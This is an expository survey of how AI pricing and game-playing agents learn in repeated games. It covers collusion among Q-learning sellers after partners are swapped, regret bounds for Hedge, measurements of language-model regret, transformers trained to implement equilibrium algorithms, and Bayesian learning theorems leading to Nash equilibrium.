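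Calvano and colleagues took the faster learning as a sign that offline training may not be useless even if it doesn't transfer directly. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the original agents could not settle until their random choices had nearly stopped, which took hundreds of thousands of periods by design, whereas the rematched agents made no random choices. To credit the difference to anything the agents had learned, we would need to know how quickly untrained agents settle without random choices, and how high their prices are when they do.

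Even a tenth of the original time is long for a real firm. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that relearning takes tens of thousands of periods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, notes that prices in a study of German petrol stations changed about once an hour. At that rate, 20,000 periods would take more than two years, and the firms would be competing at the prices they actually charge customers throughout. Eschenbaum and colleagues also think relearning in the market is too slow to be practical. A regulator who could force firms to change their pricing agents or competitors from time to time might therefore keep prices down, at least if the agents learn as slowly as these do.

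### Policies that ignore the rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to make high prices carry over to new partners without further learning. They let each agent see only its own last price, not its rival's. At the higher cost levels, the agents still learned to charge high prices, and with learning switched off they earned almost exactly as much with new partners as with their training partners. Letting them continue to learn after the change of partner reduced their profits.

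Such an agent sets its next price based only on its own last price, so once frozen it goes through the same sequence of prices whoever it is playing. It also can't punish a rival that undercuts it in every period, so the high prices are not an equilibrium. *Learning to Charge More* proves more generally that what it calls naive collusion is not an equilibrium unless the price is a Nash equilibrium of the single-period game.

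After a change of partner, the agents therefore keep a habit of charging high prices but not an ability to coordinate. This habit can still harm consumers if every firm's agent in a market has it. Eschenbaum and colleagues suggest that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate on the design of their algorithms, such as what the algorithms observe, even if each firm trains its own agent separately. But any one firm would do better to use an agent that undercuts the others, so the arrangement lasts only as long as the firms keep to their agreement on design.

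Arslan and colleagues obtained similar results in an experiment that varied both what agents could see and whom they met. Each run had four agents. In half of the runs, the agents kept the same partner for all 8,000 rounds of training, and in the other half they changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. The agents combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, but the table in effect set the prices. Keeping the same partner raised average profits by 0.27 on a scale from 0 (Nash profits) to 1 (monopoly profits).

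This happened even when agents could not see their rival's prices and so could not punish a cut. At the end of training, such agents earned 0.52 more if they had kept a permanent partner than if they had changed partners. Most of their prices were not in equilibrium, since from 80 percent of starting points, cutting the price by four steps raised profit immediately and drew no response. Arslan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Banchio and Mantegazza, think the agents' learning may have become linked. If two agents always learn from the same rounds, then when one charges a high price, the other is also rewarded for whatever it was charging. Their estimates can then rise together without either agent responding to the other. The experiments only partly supported this explanation.

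They then froze the agents that had kept one partner, and swapped their partners. Agents that could see their rival's price lost 0.33 on the profit scale, while agents that couldn't see it lost only 0.02. This matches Eschenbaum and colleagues' finding that policies that don't depend on the rival's prices survive the change.

Rematching is also limited as a test, because a loss after the swap might mean either that an agent had adapted to one particular partner or that it does badly with any agent from outside its training group. To separate these explanations, Arslan and colleagues matched simpler agents, which had only a Q-learning table, with strangers from other runs. Agents that had kept one partner lost 0.28, and agents that had changed partners throughout training lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 could be due to chance. Much of the loss may therefore come from meeting any stranger,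 and practice with three partners does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

### Beyond lookup tables

Most of this evidence concerns agents that treat every pair of prices as a separate case. Such an agent can learn how to respond to a price of 1.60 without learning anything about 1.63. Its responses to unfamiliar prices are therefore close to arbitrary, so it is not surprising that they fail to match those of an agent it did not train with. A neural network uses the same weights for all prices, so it might learn a simpler rule that works with more partners. The results also depend on the number of possible prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 200 without training the agents for longer, the price index of co-trained pairs fell from 0.64 to 0.23.

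Frick trained neural-network agents that could choose any price within a range. They could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with around a million for Q-learning, but did so less reliably. Their average profit gain was about 30 percent, below the 40 percent they would have got from choosing prices at random. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests. In the others it usually gained only a few hundredths of a percent, so these agents may be closer to equilibrium than the 36 percent figure suggests. But Frick mostly tested one-period deviations and did not calculate an exact best response to each partner, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did. He leaves rematching to future work. The losses in laser tag show that neural networks can also overfit to their partners, but nobody has shown how far this applies to pricing agents like Frick's.

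Language models might instead adapt to a new partner during play. Arslan and colleagues gave untrained models a record of their last 30 rounds and had them set prices for 500 rounds. When the record left out the rival's price, the 7-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 earned 0.38 more on the profit scale if it kept the same partner than if it changed partners every round. The 14-billion-weight version earned 0.55 more. Part of this gap arose because the records of agents that changed partners mixed several rivals together. When these agents saw only their earlier rounds with their current partner, the gap for the smaller model shrank by about half. Two models from other developers charged high prices with or without a permanent partner. All of these models are small and old by current standards and used the same prompt, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

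Adaptation by one agent during play does not always restore coordination. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents reached sustained high prices after an average of 195 rounds. The researchers then paired a language model with a Q-learning agent that had already trained with another Q-learner. The language model tried to establish cooperative prices, but the Q-learner did not respond, and none of the ten runs settled within 1,000 rounds. The result was the same when the Q-learner could keep updating its table. This isn't surprising, since Calvano and colleagues' agents needed far more than 1,000 periods to adjust even to partners that learned the same way.

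## Can a model with fixed weights learn well enough during play to have low regret?

The frozen pricing agents remembered only the last pair of prices, so they could learn very little about a new partner. A network that takes the whole history of play as input can learn much more, even with fixed weights. A learning algorithm is itself a fixed rule for choosing the next action from past experience, and a frozen network can implement such a rule.

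Hedge, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997, is a good example because it is so simple. It is the plain form of the multiplicative weights algorithm. Before each round, Hedge adds up what every action would have earned so far against the moves the other players actually made. If U(a) is the total for action a, it plays a with probability

p(a) = exp(ηU(a)) / Σ exp(ηU(b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b, and η is a positive number called the step size. In natural-gradient training, each action's logit rises at a rate equal to its payoff. Hedge does the same thing in discrete steps, but it can read the totals off the record of play, so nothing in the formula has to change.

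Suppose Row plays Chicken using Hedge with η = 0.1, and Column has yielded in five of the first six rounds. Daring in every round would have earned Row 35 and yielding in every round would have earned 32, so Hedge dares with probability 0.57. If Column keeps yielding at this rate, the difference grows from 3 to 30 by round sixty, and the probability of daring rises to 0.95 even though η stays at 0.1.

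*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows that a single attention layer can run Hedge. Attention lets a transformer, the type of network behind language models, combine information from all parts of its input. Suppose the input lists the loss that each action would have brought in each past round. With suitable weights, the layer multiplies every loss by the same negative number, −k, and adds up the results for each action. A softmax then turns these sums into exactly the probabilities that Hedge with step size k would assign.

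A network with fixed weights is a strategy for the repeated game, at least while the history fits in its input. This is also true of a language model whose learning rule nobody can write down.

### What still changes after training

The model's context grows during play, and the software around the model can store other material between games. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of using material from earlier games, all of which leave the weights unchanged. One adds complete transcripts of those games to the prompt. Another, called Reflexion, has the model write down lessons after each game. A third, EvoTest, rewrites the prompt and a small program that extracts information about the state of the game.

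A model with fixed weights may also respond differently to the same events when the record of play describes them differently. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) tests this in a repeated routing game by varying whether the record shows language models their past payoffs or their past regret.

Some developers do update weights from live use. The coding-tool company Cursor trains its Tab model, which suggests code edits, with a policy gradient that needs samples from the current policy. Cursor gets these by releasing a new version and collecting data on how users respond, which it reported took 1.5 to 2 hours. In March 2026, Cursor described a similar process for its coding model Composer, which learns from billions of tokens of user interactions and can produce a new checkpoint every five hours.

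These systems fall between training-time and in-play learning, because their weights change after deployment in response to what happens there. But each checkpoint's weights stay fixed while it is in use. An opponent that played 200 rounds in an hour would usually face a single set of weights, and the next update would pool that opponent's moves with everyone else's. So in most individual encounters, the agent still has to learn through its context and memory.

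### How fast Hedge learns

Hedge guarantees low regret whatever the other players do. To see why, let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, let n be the number of actions, and let W be the sum of exp(ηU(a)) over all actions. Before the first round W is n. After T rounds it is at least exp(η × the best action's total), because that is one of the terms in the sum. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, implies that ln W rises in each round by at most η times Hedge's expected payoff plus η²/8. Hence

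η × (best action's total) − ln n ≤ η × (Hedge's total) + η²T/8,

and so

regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln n / T). Dividing by T then gives

regret per round ≤ √(ln n / (2T)).

For two actions, the guarantee improves as follows.

| Rounds | Bound on regret per round | Time at one round a week | Time at one round an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.083 | 1 year | 2 days |
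| 200 | 0.042 | 4 years | 8 days |
| 3,470 | 0.01 | 67 years | 5 months |
| 10 million | 0.0002 | 190,000 years | 1,100 years |

Training runs of millions of episodes are routine, so a developer can reach the bottom row of this table in a simulator, but a purchasing agent that deals with one supplier each week will never get past the second row.

The bound scales with the range of the payoffs. In Chicken they run from 0 to 7, so after 50 rounds Hedge could still have a regret of 0.58 per round. The number of rounds needed grows slowly with the number of actions: with 15 prices to choose from, reaching 0.01 takes about 13,500 rounds. A player that sees only the payoff of the action it took needs many more rounds, because it has to try the others. The usual guarantee for EXP3, a version of Hedge for this situation, requires 4n times as many rounds, where n is the number of actions, which is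 about 28,000 for two actions. All these figures are worst cases, and an agent whose opponents are predictable may do far better.

Freezing the weights can also freeze the step size, η. For two actions and 50 rounds, the best η is about 1/3. If play continues beyond that with the same η, the first term of the bound shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at η/8, or about 0.04 per round. Hedge can actually lose this much. Suppose the two actions alternate, with one yielding 1 and the other 0 in each round. In odd rounds the totals are level, so Hedge mixes equally and earns 1/2 on average. In even rounds it shifts about η/4 of probability towards the action that has just yielded 1, which now yields 0. A fixed action would have averaged 1/2, so Hedge loses about η/8 per round for as long as play continues. Reducing η as the history grows fixes this, but a frozen network can do so only if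 it learned during training to account for the number of rounds.

Losing the record has a similar effect. If an agent runs Hedge but loses its memory every 50 rounds, its guaranteed bound on average regret stays at 0.083 however long it plays. Hedge needs little memory, though. In Chicken, a note with two running totals would be enough even after a million rounds.

### What low regret achieves

If every player's average regret approaches zero as play continues, the distribution of their joint actions approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. In a shorter game, low regret gives an approximate equilibrium of the same kind. For example, if no player's regret exceeds 0.083 per round after 50 rounds, no player could have gained more than 0.083 per round by playing the same action every time.

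*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) notes that players' choices can be correlated in the joint record even if the players share no source of randomness. The correlation arises because they respond to the same past events. It disappears when a developer averages each player's training policies separately, as happened in Battle of the Sexes. Agents that learn during play avoid this problem because they have already received the payoffs in the record, and nobody has to extract a policy from it.

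But a coarse correlated equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everybody else. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that two sellers with no regret in this sense can sustain arbitrarily high collusive prices in a standard duopoly model. A regulator could therefore infer little about prices from the fact that both sellers' agents had low regret.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It measures how much a player would have gained by replacing each action with some other every time it was used, for instance by charging 1.60 whenever it had charged 1.80, rather than by playing one fixed action throughout. If every player's swap regret per round approaches zero, the record of play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. The same paper proves that sellers with no swap regret belong to the class of agents that cannot collude in its model.

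As Park and Ozdaglar explain, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build a learner with low swap regret from copies of Hedge. The learner runs one copy for each action, and the copy for action i sets the probabilities of playing each action in place of i. The learner then chooses its own probabilities so that they stay the same when every action is replaced this way. After the round, each copy receives the payoffs scaled by the probability the learner gave to that copy's action. The learner's swap regret is at most the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets, so if each copy's average regret per round goes to zero, the learner's average swap regret does too.

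### The regret of language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* compared language models with algorithms like Hedge. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B, all of which newer models have long since overtaken. Before each round, they showed the model the loss, from 0 to 10, that every action would have brought in every past round, and asked it to give a probability for each action. They told it to use the history but not how, and did not ask it to minimise regret.

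Some sequences of losses were random, while others followed a straight line or a sine wave. Because the model reads the whole history in every round, the cost of a run grows with the square of its length. The researchers therefore used the cheaper GPT-4o for runs of 100 and 200 rounds, and for runs of 500 rounds they replaced the history with a running total for each action. They also had models play against each other in six types of two-player game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 100 random games with three or four players. They gave each model the payoffs its own actions would have earned in past rounds, but never the full payoff table.

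In most of these tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and in most of the games it was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms. GPT-4's regret was occasionally negative, which means it did better than any fixed action would have.

Even when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, learning can be very slow. The researchers tested for this slower growth by fitting regret to a power of the number of rounds and checking whether the exponent was below 1. In the 500-round runs with random losses, the exponent was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and between 0.60 and 0.64 for an algorithm equivalent to Hedge. At these rates, GPT-4o needs about 100 times as many rounds to halve its regret per round, while the algorithm needs six or seven times as many. A model can therefore pass this test and still be far from equilibrium after as many rounds as a real deployment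 would allow.

The researchers then looked for loss sequences on which GPT-4 would fail. It did well when the better action alternated, because it detected the pattern and predicted the next loss. In a variant, the alternation stopped partway through and one action stayed better from then on. GPT-4 had negative regret on this variant when it saw the full history, but did much worse than the standard algorithms when it saw only running totals. Hedge uses only these totals, so GPT-4 was evidently using a different method that relied on the order of events.

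GPT-4 failed to keep its regret low when the researchers added noise to the alternating losses and when they used an adaptive sequence. The adaptive sequence assigned a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 had given the higher probability and a loss of 0 to the other. An agent that puts 90 percent probability on one action loses 9 per round on average under this rule, while at least one of the two fixed actions loses no more than 5. Its average regret therefore stays at or above 4 per round. Hedge avoids this because it keeps its probabilities close to one half while the two actions' total losses are close. In both cases, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

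This matters because a no-regret learner must do well on every sequence, so a single failure shows that a model isn't one, however many other sequences it does well on. In matching pennies, an opponent who can predict which side an agent is more likely to choose can make it face a sequence very like the adaptive one.

The paper also offers an explanation for the low regret in the other tests. Suppose the training text often contains noisy evidence about several options, followed by the option that was really best. To predict such text well, a language model must estimate how likely each option is to be best, given the evidence. If the noise is Gaussian, doing this in a game is equivalent to adding random noise to each action's total and choosing the best, a known no-regret algorithm called follow-the-perturbed-leader. A statistical model of this kind, fitted to GPT-4's choices, predicted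 them well where its regret was low and badly where it failed. So even if the explanation is right about the successes, it does not account for the failures.

A separate difficulty arises when the model sees only the payoffs of actions it has tried. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about how to solve such a task 87 percent of the time. In 58 percent of those cases, it still chose the tried action with the best results so far instead of the one its reasoning supported. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning reduced the regret of two smaller Gemma 2 models.

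### What newer models can do

Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that language models still struggle with simple tasks of this kind, but the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025 and tested older models. *Learn2Play Bench*, from October 2026, is a better guide to how well current models learn from experience, although it measures scores instead of regret. Its 20 text games have hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Agents play each game five or ten times and can carry information from one attempt to the next.

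All eleven models improved with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and gained 23.0 points between its first and last few attempts. GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 and the much weaker GPT-5 Mini gained 9.2. Li and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini with and without a record of earlier attempts. Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points without a record and 16.9 with complete transcripts, while Opus 5 lost 5.1 without a record and gained 11.4 with complete transcripts. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference is clear evidence of in-play learning.

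Li and colleagues conclude that complete records can support better learning than summaries, because a model that has drawn a wrong lesson can go back to the evidence. In one game, after a combination of ingredients failed, an EvoTest agent added a rule to its prompt that forbade many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The scores support this conclusion for Kimi K3, but for Opus 5 several methods that summarise did about as well as complete transcripts or better.

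They also found that agents often stop looking for better strategies once they have one that partly works. In a long game, this habit would keep regret from vanishing, because the agent would go on earning less than it could have with an alternative it never tried. These games also have no opponent who adapts, so an agent can keep relying on any fixed rule it discovers. A rule about another player may stop being true as soon as the agent acts on it. The results make it likely that current models would have much lower regret than GPT-4 in many repeated games, but they don't show whether the models would pass the adaptive test.

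### Training a network to have low regret

Developers can also train for low regret directly. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* introduced a method that generates many sequences of losses, runs the network on each, calculates its regret and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The method gives more weight to the sequences with the highest regret, to approximate the worst case. It doesn't require labels for the correct actions. Small transformers trained this way did about as well as standard algorithms on the noisy and adaptive sequences where GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 still had lower regret than these transformers in random repeated games.

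Park and Ozdaglar proved that when a one-layer network is trained this way on random losses over T rounds, the weights that implement Hedge with a step size of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, are a stationary point. The gradient there is zero, so training would stay at those weights if it reached them, but the theorem does not show that it would reach them. To test whether it would, they trained three networks from random weights with three actions and 20 rounds. On average, the resulting policies put only 2.7 percent of the probability on different actions than Hedge did.

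Even so, 20 rounds is not enough to get very close to equilibrium. In an uneven version of rock-paper-scissors, a player could still have gained up to 0.083 per round by committing to one action against the one-layer networks' average play, compared with 0.111 if both sides had played every action with equal probability. With two-layer networks, the possible gain fell to 0.047. These networks also learn a step size suited to the length of game they trained on, so in a much longer game they could stop getting closer to equilibrium, as Hedge does with a fixed η.

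This method is hard to apply to language models, which express their decisions in sampled text instead of numbers that a gradient can pass through. In *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by having the model produce several runs of each scenario, then fine-tuning it to imitate the runs with the lowest regret, including the reasoning it wrote. They then repeat the process with the improved model. They can calculate regret because they created the payoffs, but the model doesn't need this information once it is deployed.

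They applied the method to three small open models and to GPT-4o mini, and reported better decisions on tasks that differed from the training tasks in length, number of actions and setting. In a simpler version with numerical inputs, one-layer transformers were trained on 25 rounds, and the growth of their regret was still slowing at 100 rounds. Their weights came close to those of Hedge. In this approach, training-time learning produces a rule for in-play learning, and the equilibrium guarantee depends on how good that rule is.

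### Transformers that carry out equilibrium algorithms

Hedge ignores any state of the world that carries over from one round to the next. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers as Game Players* that transformers can also learn in two-player zero-sum games that move between states. They recorded an established algorithm playing many different games, trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's choices from the history of play, then froze the weights and had the transformer play new games.

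One of the algorithms, V-learning, lets each player learn from its own actions and rewards without seeing what the opponent did. The first main part of the proof constructs a set of transformer weights that carries out V-learning exactly. The second shows that a transformer trained to imitate V-learning comes close to it, given enough recorded games. Together they imply that after G episodes of a new game, the transformer's distance from equilibrium is at most the sum of two errors. V-learning's own error shrinks in proportion to 1/√G. The imitation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of games in the training data, but it grows with the length of play. Doubling the length of play therefore requires at least four times as many training games to keep the imitation error the same.

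The training data must also include the actions that V-learning would have taken in states that play never reached. An equilibrium policy must do well against an opponent who deviates, and a deviation may lead to one of those states. The frozen pricing agents were weak against such deviations.

Two features of the result limit what it implies about deployed agents. First, the number of layers in the construction grows in proportion to the total number of moves across all episodes, because V-learning calculates each value from earlier ones. A network of fixed depth can therefore follow the construction for only a limited number of moves, although a language model might get around this by writing intermediate results into its context. Second, the guarantee applies to the policy that V-learning's output rule builds from the record, not to the transformer's current behaviour, so the gap between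 the average and the last iterate also occurs within a single frozen network.

Shi and colleagues ran small experiments, training transformers on 10 or 20 games and testing them on 10 others. With 20 training games, the transformers moved towards equilibrium about as well as the algorithms they imitated, but with 10 they did worse.

Such proofs show only that the architecture has suitable weights, and a transformer with other weights may learn nothing from its history. Shi and colleagues obtain suitable weights by training on the play of an algorithm that finds equilibria. Ordinary language models learn mostly from human text, which contains few records of V-learning, so the theorem is no reason to expect the same behaviour from them. For those models we have to rely on measurements like the ones above.

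A transformer's behaviour in play also depends on whose play it learns to imitate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained a transformer to exploit its opponents instead of finding an equilibrium. They created a wide range of fixed opponents, some random and some taken from successive stages of counterfactual regret minimisation. For each opponent, they trained an agent with the policy-gradient method PPO and recorded its whole learning history, from early mistakes to later success. The transformer then learned to predict the next action in these histories. To do that well, it had to reproduce the agents' improvement as well as their final policies.

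The transformer played two- and three-player versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the card game Goofspiel with its weights frozen. It earned more within a limited number of games against an unfamiliar opponent than an equilibrium strategy, which is safe but doesn't take advantage of mistakes. It also generally learned faster than a new PPO agent. In two-player Leduc poker, it beat a network that had trained on the same opponents and kept updating its weights during the test. So freezing an agent's weights doesn't have to make it adapt more slowly, if training has already taught it how to adapt.

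Against opponents close to equilibrium, the transformer did about as well as an equilibrium strategy in the two-player games, but worse in three-player Leduc poker and Goofspiel. Every opponent in these experiments followed a fixed policy, so a good learner only had to find the best response and keep playing it. If the opponent is learning too, the best response keeps changing, and the researchers left that case to future work.

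## Do agents that predict one another during play reach a Nash equilibrium?

An algorithm such as Hedge keeps its regret low without modeling its opponent, using only a running total of what each action would have earned. A language model can try to read the record of play, guess the opponent's strategy, and work out a good response. If all the players do this, each is trying to predict others who are trying to predict it. Economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, such players end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game or something close to one. They have argued ever since about whether those assumptions can hold.

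### From beliefs to equilibrium play

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. Each player starts with a belief that assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be following. These strategies cover the whole repeated game, so an opponent that learns, retaliates or forgives is still following a single strategy. After every round, the player updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the move just seen, then rescales the results to add up to one. It acts to maximise its expected discounted payoff given that belief.

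Suppose Row is playing repeated Chicken and thinks Column is equally likely to be using any of three strategies: always yield, yield until Row dares and then dare forever, or toss a fair coin every round to decide. Both players yield for ten rounds. The coin strategy would produce ten yields with probability 1/1,024, so the probability Row assigns to it falls from 1/3 to 1/2,049. The other two strategies remain equally likely, and Row now expects Column to yield in the next round with probability above 0.999.

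The theorem depends on a condition known as a grain of truth. In its simplest form, each player must give some positive probability to the strategy that the others are actually following. Kalai and Lehrer require slightly less than this. No player may assign zero probability to an event, including a long-run pattern, that has positive probability under the true strategies. Suppose Row is certain that Column decides by tossing a fair coin, but Column actually yields 60 percent of the time. Row considers every finite run of moves possible but gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 60 percent, so the condition fails and no amount of play will change Row's belief.

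A grain of truth is enough because it limits how often a player can be surprised. Suppose Column's strategy involves no randomness and Row gives it a prior probability of one in a thousand. The probability that Row's belief assigns to the whole sequence of Column's moves can never fall below one in a thousand, since the true strategy alone contributes that much. But each time Column makes a move that Row thought less likely than not, this probability falls by more than half. Such surprises can therefore happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts. With a prior of one in a million, the limit is 19. The argument doesn't limit when the surprises come, though. If Column's strategy is to start daring in round 5,000, Row may forecast perfectly until then and still be surprised.

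Kalai and Lehrer prove that forecasts become accurate in the long run even when strategies involve randomness. The forecasts are accurate about what the players actually do, but not necessarily about what would happen if one of them did something else. As long as Row yields, it can't tell whether Column would always yield or would punish a dare. Daring would reveal which, and would earn Row 7 a round if Column always yields, but 7 once and 2 a round from then on if Column punishes. If the two are equally likely and Row weights each round's payoff at more than 0.4 times the previous round's, Row does better to keep yielding for 6 a round, so it never finds out.

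If such players forecast actual play accurately, they nevertheless play as they would in some Nash equilibrium. Suppose we leave what both players do in actual play unchanged, but replace what Column would do if Row deviated with what Row expected Column to do. Play stays the same, because Row never deviates. Row's beliefs are now correct, and Row was already responding to them as well as it could, so it has no profitable deviation. Changing Row's responses to Column's deviations in the same way gives a Nash equilibrium with the same play as before. If the forecasts are only nearly accurate, play is close to that of an approximate equilibrium.

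So the theorem is about the resulting play, and the agents' strategies may not form a Nash equilibrium. The agents may be in only a self-confirming equilibrium, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suspected of their pricing agents. The theorem also doesn't specify which equilibrium the players will reach. In the Chicken example, Row's initial beliefs determine which one they reach.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about uncoupled learning doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's result, because the players in that result use the whole history and start with beliefs that don't rule out each other's strategies.

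### Beliefs that leave out the truth

The grain-of-truth requirement can be hard to meet, even for a player that spreads its belief over a wide range of strategies. The opponent's strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs, which may make it more complicated than any strategy in that range.

Players who use fictitious play can rule out their opponent's actual strategy from the start, because each is in effect a Bayesian who is sure that the opponent draws every action from a fixed distribution. This happens to both players in Fudenberg and Levine's example, where they switch actions in step forever.

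In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that in many repeated games, if players optimise against beliefs that meet a certain diversity condition, each will choose a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) extended the result to a large class of two-player games, in which no beliefs can satisfy conditions of diversity, learnability and consistency together. Roughly, if a player's beliefs are broad enough for it to learn any strategy in a varied set, its best response to those beliefs will lie outside the set that a similar opponent can learn.

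Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Suppose that neither player randomises and that each learns to predict the other's next move almost perfectly. Each would then win almost every round, which is impossible because one player's win is the other's loss. At least one of them must therefore fail to learn to predict the other. They could avoid this failure if each tossed a fair coin and was sure from the start that the other would do the same, but then they would have been in equilibrium before they learned anything.

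Nachbar's results imply that open-mindedness and good sense alone don't guarantee that Bayesian players will reach equilibrium, although economists had hoped to show that they do. The results don't rule out Bayesian players reaching equilibrium in some cases.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that Nachbar's requirement was stronger than convergence needs. It is enough that players can learn the play that arises when they optimise, even if they can't learn every strategy in some varied set. Norman proved that players can meet this weaker requirement in many of the games that Nachbar's results cover, including coordination games.

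The equilibrium result does not cover some games, which Norman labels MM\*. As Kang (2026) explains in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, a game is MM\* if every player would get less than their minmax payoff by openly committing to a single action. The minmax payoff is the lowest level to which opponents can hold a player who responds as well as possible to them. The payoff from commitment assumes that opponents respond in their own best interest, with any ties going against the player. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the minmax payoff is 1/2 and commitment brings 0, so the game is MM\*. Chicken is not MM\*, because the minmax payoff is 2 but a driver who commits to daring gets 7, since the other then prefers to yield.

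The condition excludes only some games without a pure equilibrium, not all of them as Kang's description suggests. In a game between an inspector and a firm, for example, the firm obeys the rules only if it expects an inspection, and the inspector would rather stay at home if the firm obeys. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. But if the inspector does well by committing to inspect, because the firm then obeys, the game is not MM\*, so the condition does not exclude it. The excluded games are those in which being predictable hurts every player. They include matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, which are zero-sum games where low regret does bring the players' average strategies to equilibrium.

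### Responding to a single guess

The players in these theorems weigh every hypothesis about their opponent and calculate the best response to the whole mixture. Kang doubts that language models do this, because they produce output by sampling and because, in experiments Kang cites, their choices did not follow from the probabilities they reported. Kang therefore models an agent that uses "posterior-sampling best response": it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current belief, and plays a best response as if that hypothesis were true.

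Responding to a single guess costs something, and Kang puts a limit on the cost. Scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, let p(g) be the probability the agent gives to hypothesis g, and let M(g) be the most it could earn if g were true. By responding to the whole mixture, an agent can expect at most Σ p(g)M(g). If g is true, the sampling agent draws it with probability p(g) and then earns M(g), and if it draws something else it earns at least 0. It can therefore expect at least Σ p(g)²M(g). The difference between the two is at most

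1 − Σ p(g)²,

which is the chance that two independent draws from the agent's belief would disagree.

If the agent gives one hypothesis a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is at most about 0.02. With eight equally likely hypotheses, the bound is 0.875, which guarantees almost nothing.

These are worst cases. Kang proves the same bound for an agent that looks only at the current round, which we can check using Chicken. Suppose Row is 90 percent sure that Column will yield. Daring brings 6.3 on average and yielding 5.6, so daring is best. If Row samples its action instead, it dares nine times out of ten and averages 6.23. That is 0.07 less than it would get by always daring, a loss of 1 percent of the range of payoffs, compared with a bound of 18 percent.

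The loss disappears only if the agent's belief settles. Kang assumes that each agent has a finite set of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy, and that actual play eventually moves nearly all the probability to hypotheses that present the agent with the same decision problem as the truth. Under these assumptions, and outside MM\* games, play eventually comes as close as desired to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. As with Kalai and Lehrer, this holds for the play that occurs, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes.

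Kang points out that an opponent that is itself learning is not an obstacle, as long as its strategy for the whole repeated game stays the same. Frozen weights make this assumption more plausible. If a developer updated one agent's weights halfway through the game, the opponent would face a new rule that past play could not have revealed.

The third assumption is stricter than it looks. It fails in the example of the two drivers, where "always yield" and "yield until Row dares" call for different responses but look the same for as long as both drivers yield. A sampling agent would draw "always yield" half the time, dare, and so find out whether Column punishes daring. That is an advantage over Kalai and Lehrer's careful optimiser, but it could also destroy a profitable arrangement. When checking the assumption, Kang avoids this issue by using menus that leave out strategies such as "always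 cooperate", although that is the hypothesis that would give an agent a reason to test whether its opponent's threats are real.

Kang also analyses simpler agents, which predict only the next move and choose whatever is best for the current round. They can settle into an equilibrium of the stage game, but their reasoning would not lead them to give up an immediate gain for the sake of later rounds. Another extension covers agents that do not know their own payoffs and see only noisy samples of them. Such an agent draws one guess about its payoffs and another about its opponent.

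### Two hundred rounds with Qwen

Kang tested these predictions with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from Alibaba, in five repeated games. The first two are the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. In the third, two brands choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. In the fourth, a helper decides whether to help and a recipient decides whether to work. In the fifth, a seller chooses high or low quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

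Each run paired two fresh copies of the model, which saw all past actions but could not otherwise communicate. A run lasted at least 200 rounds, and each further round followed with probability 0.75. Kang ran each game 20 times under each of three procedures and scored rounds 190 to 200. In the Base procedure, the model chose an action with its usual reasoning switched off. In the "predict, then act" procedure, from earlier work by Akata and colleagues, the model predicted the opponent's next move and then chose its own. In the sampling procedure, the model guessed which strategy from a list the opponent was using, and a planning program chose the response.

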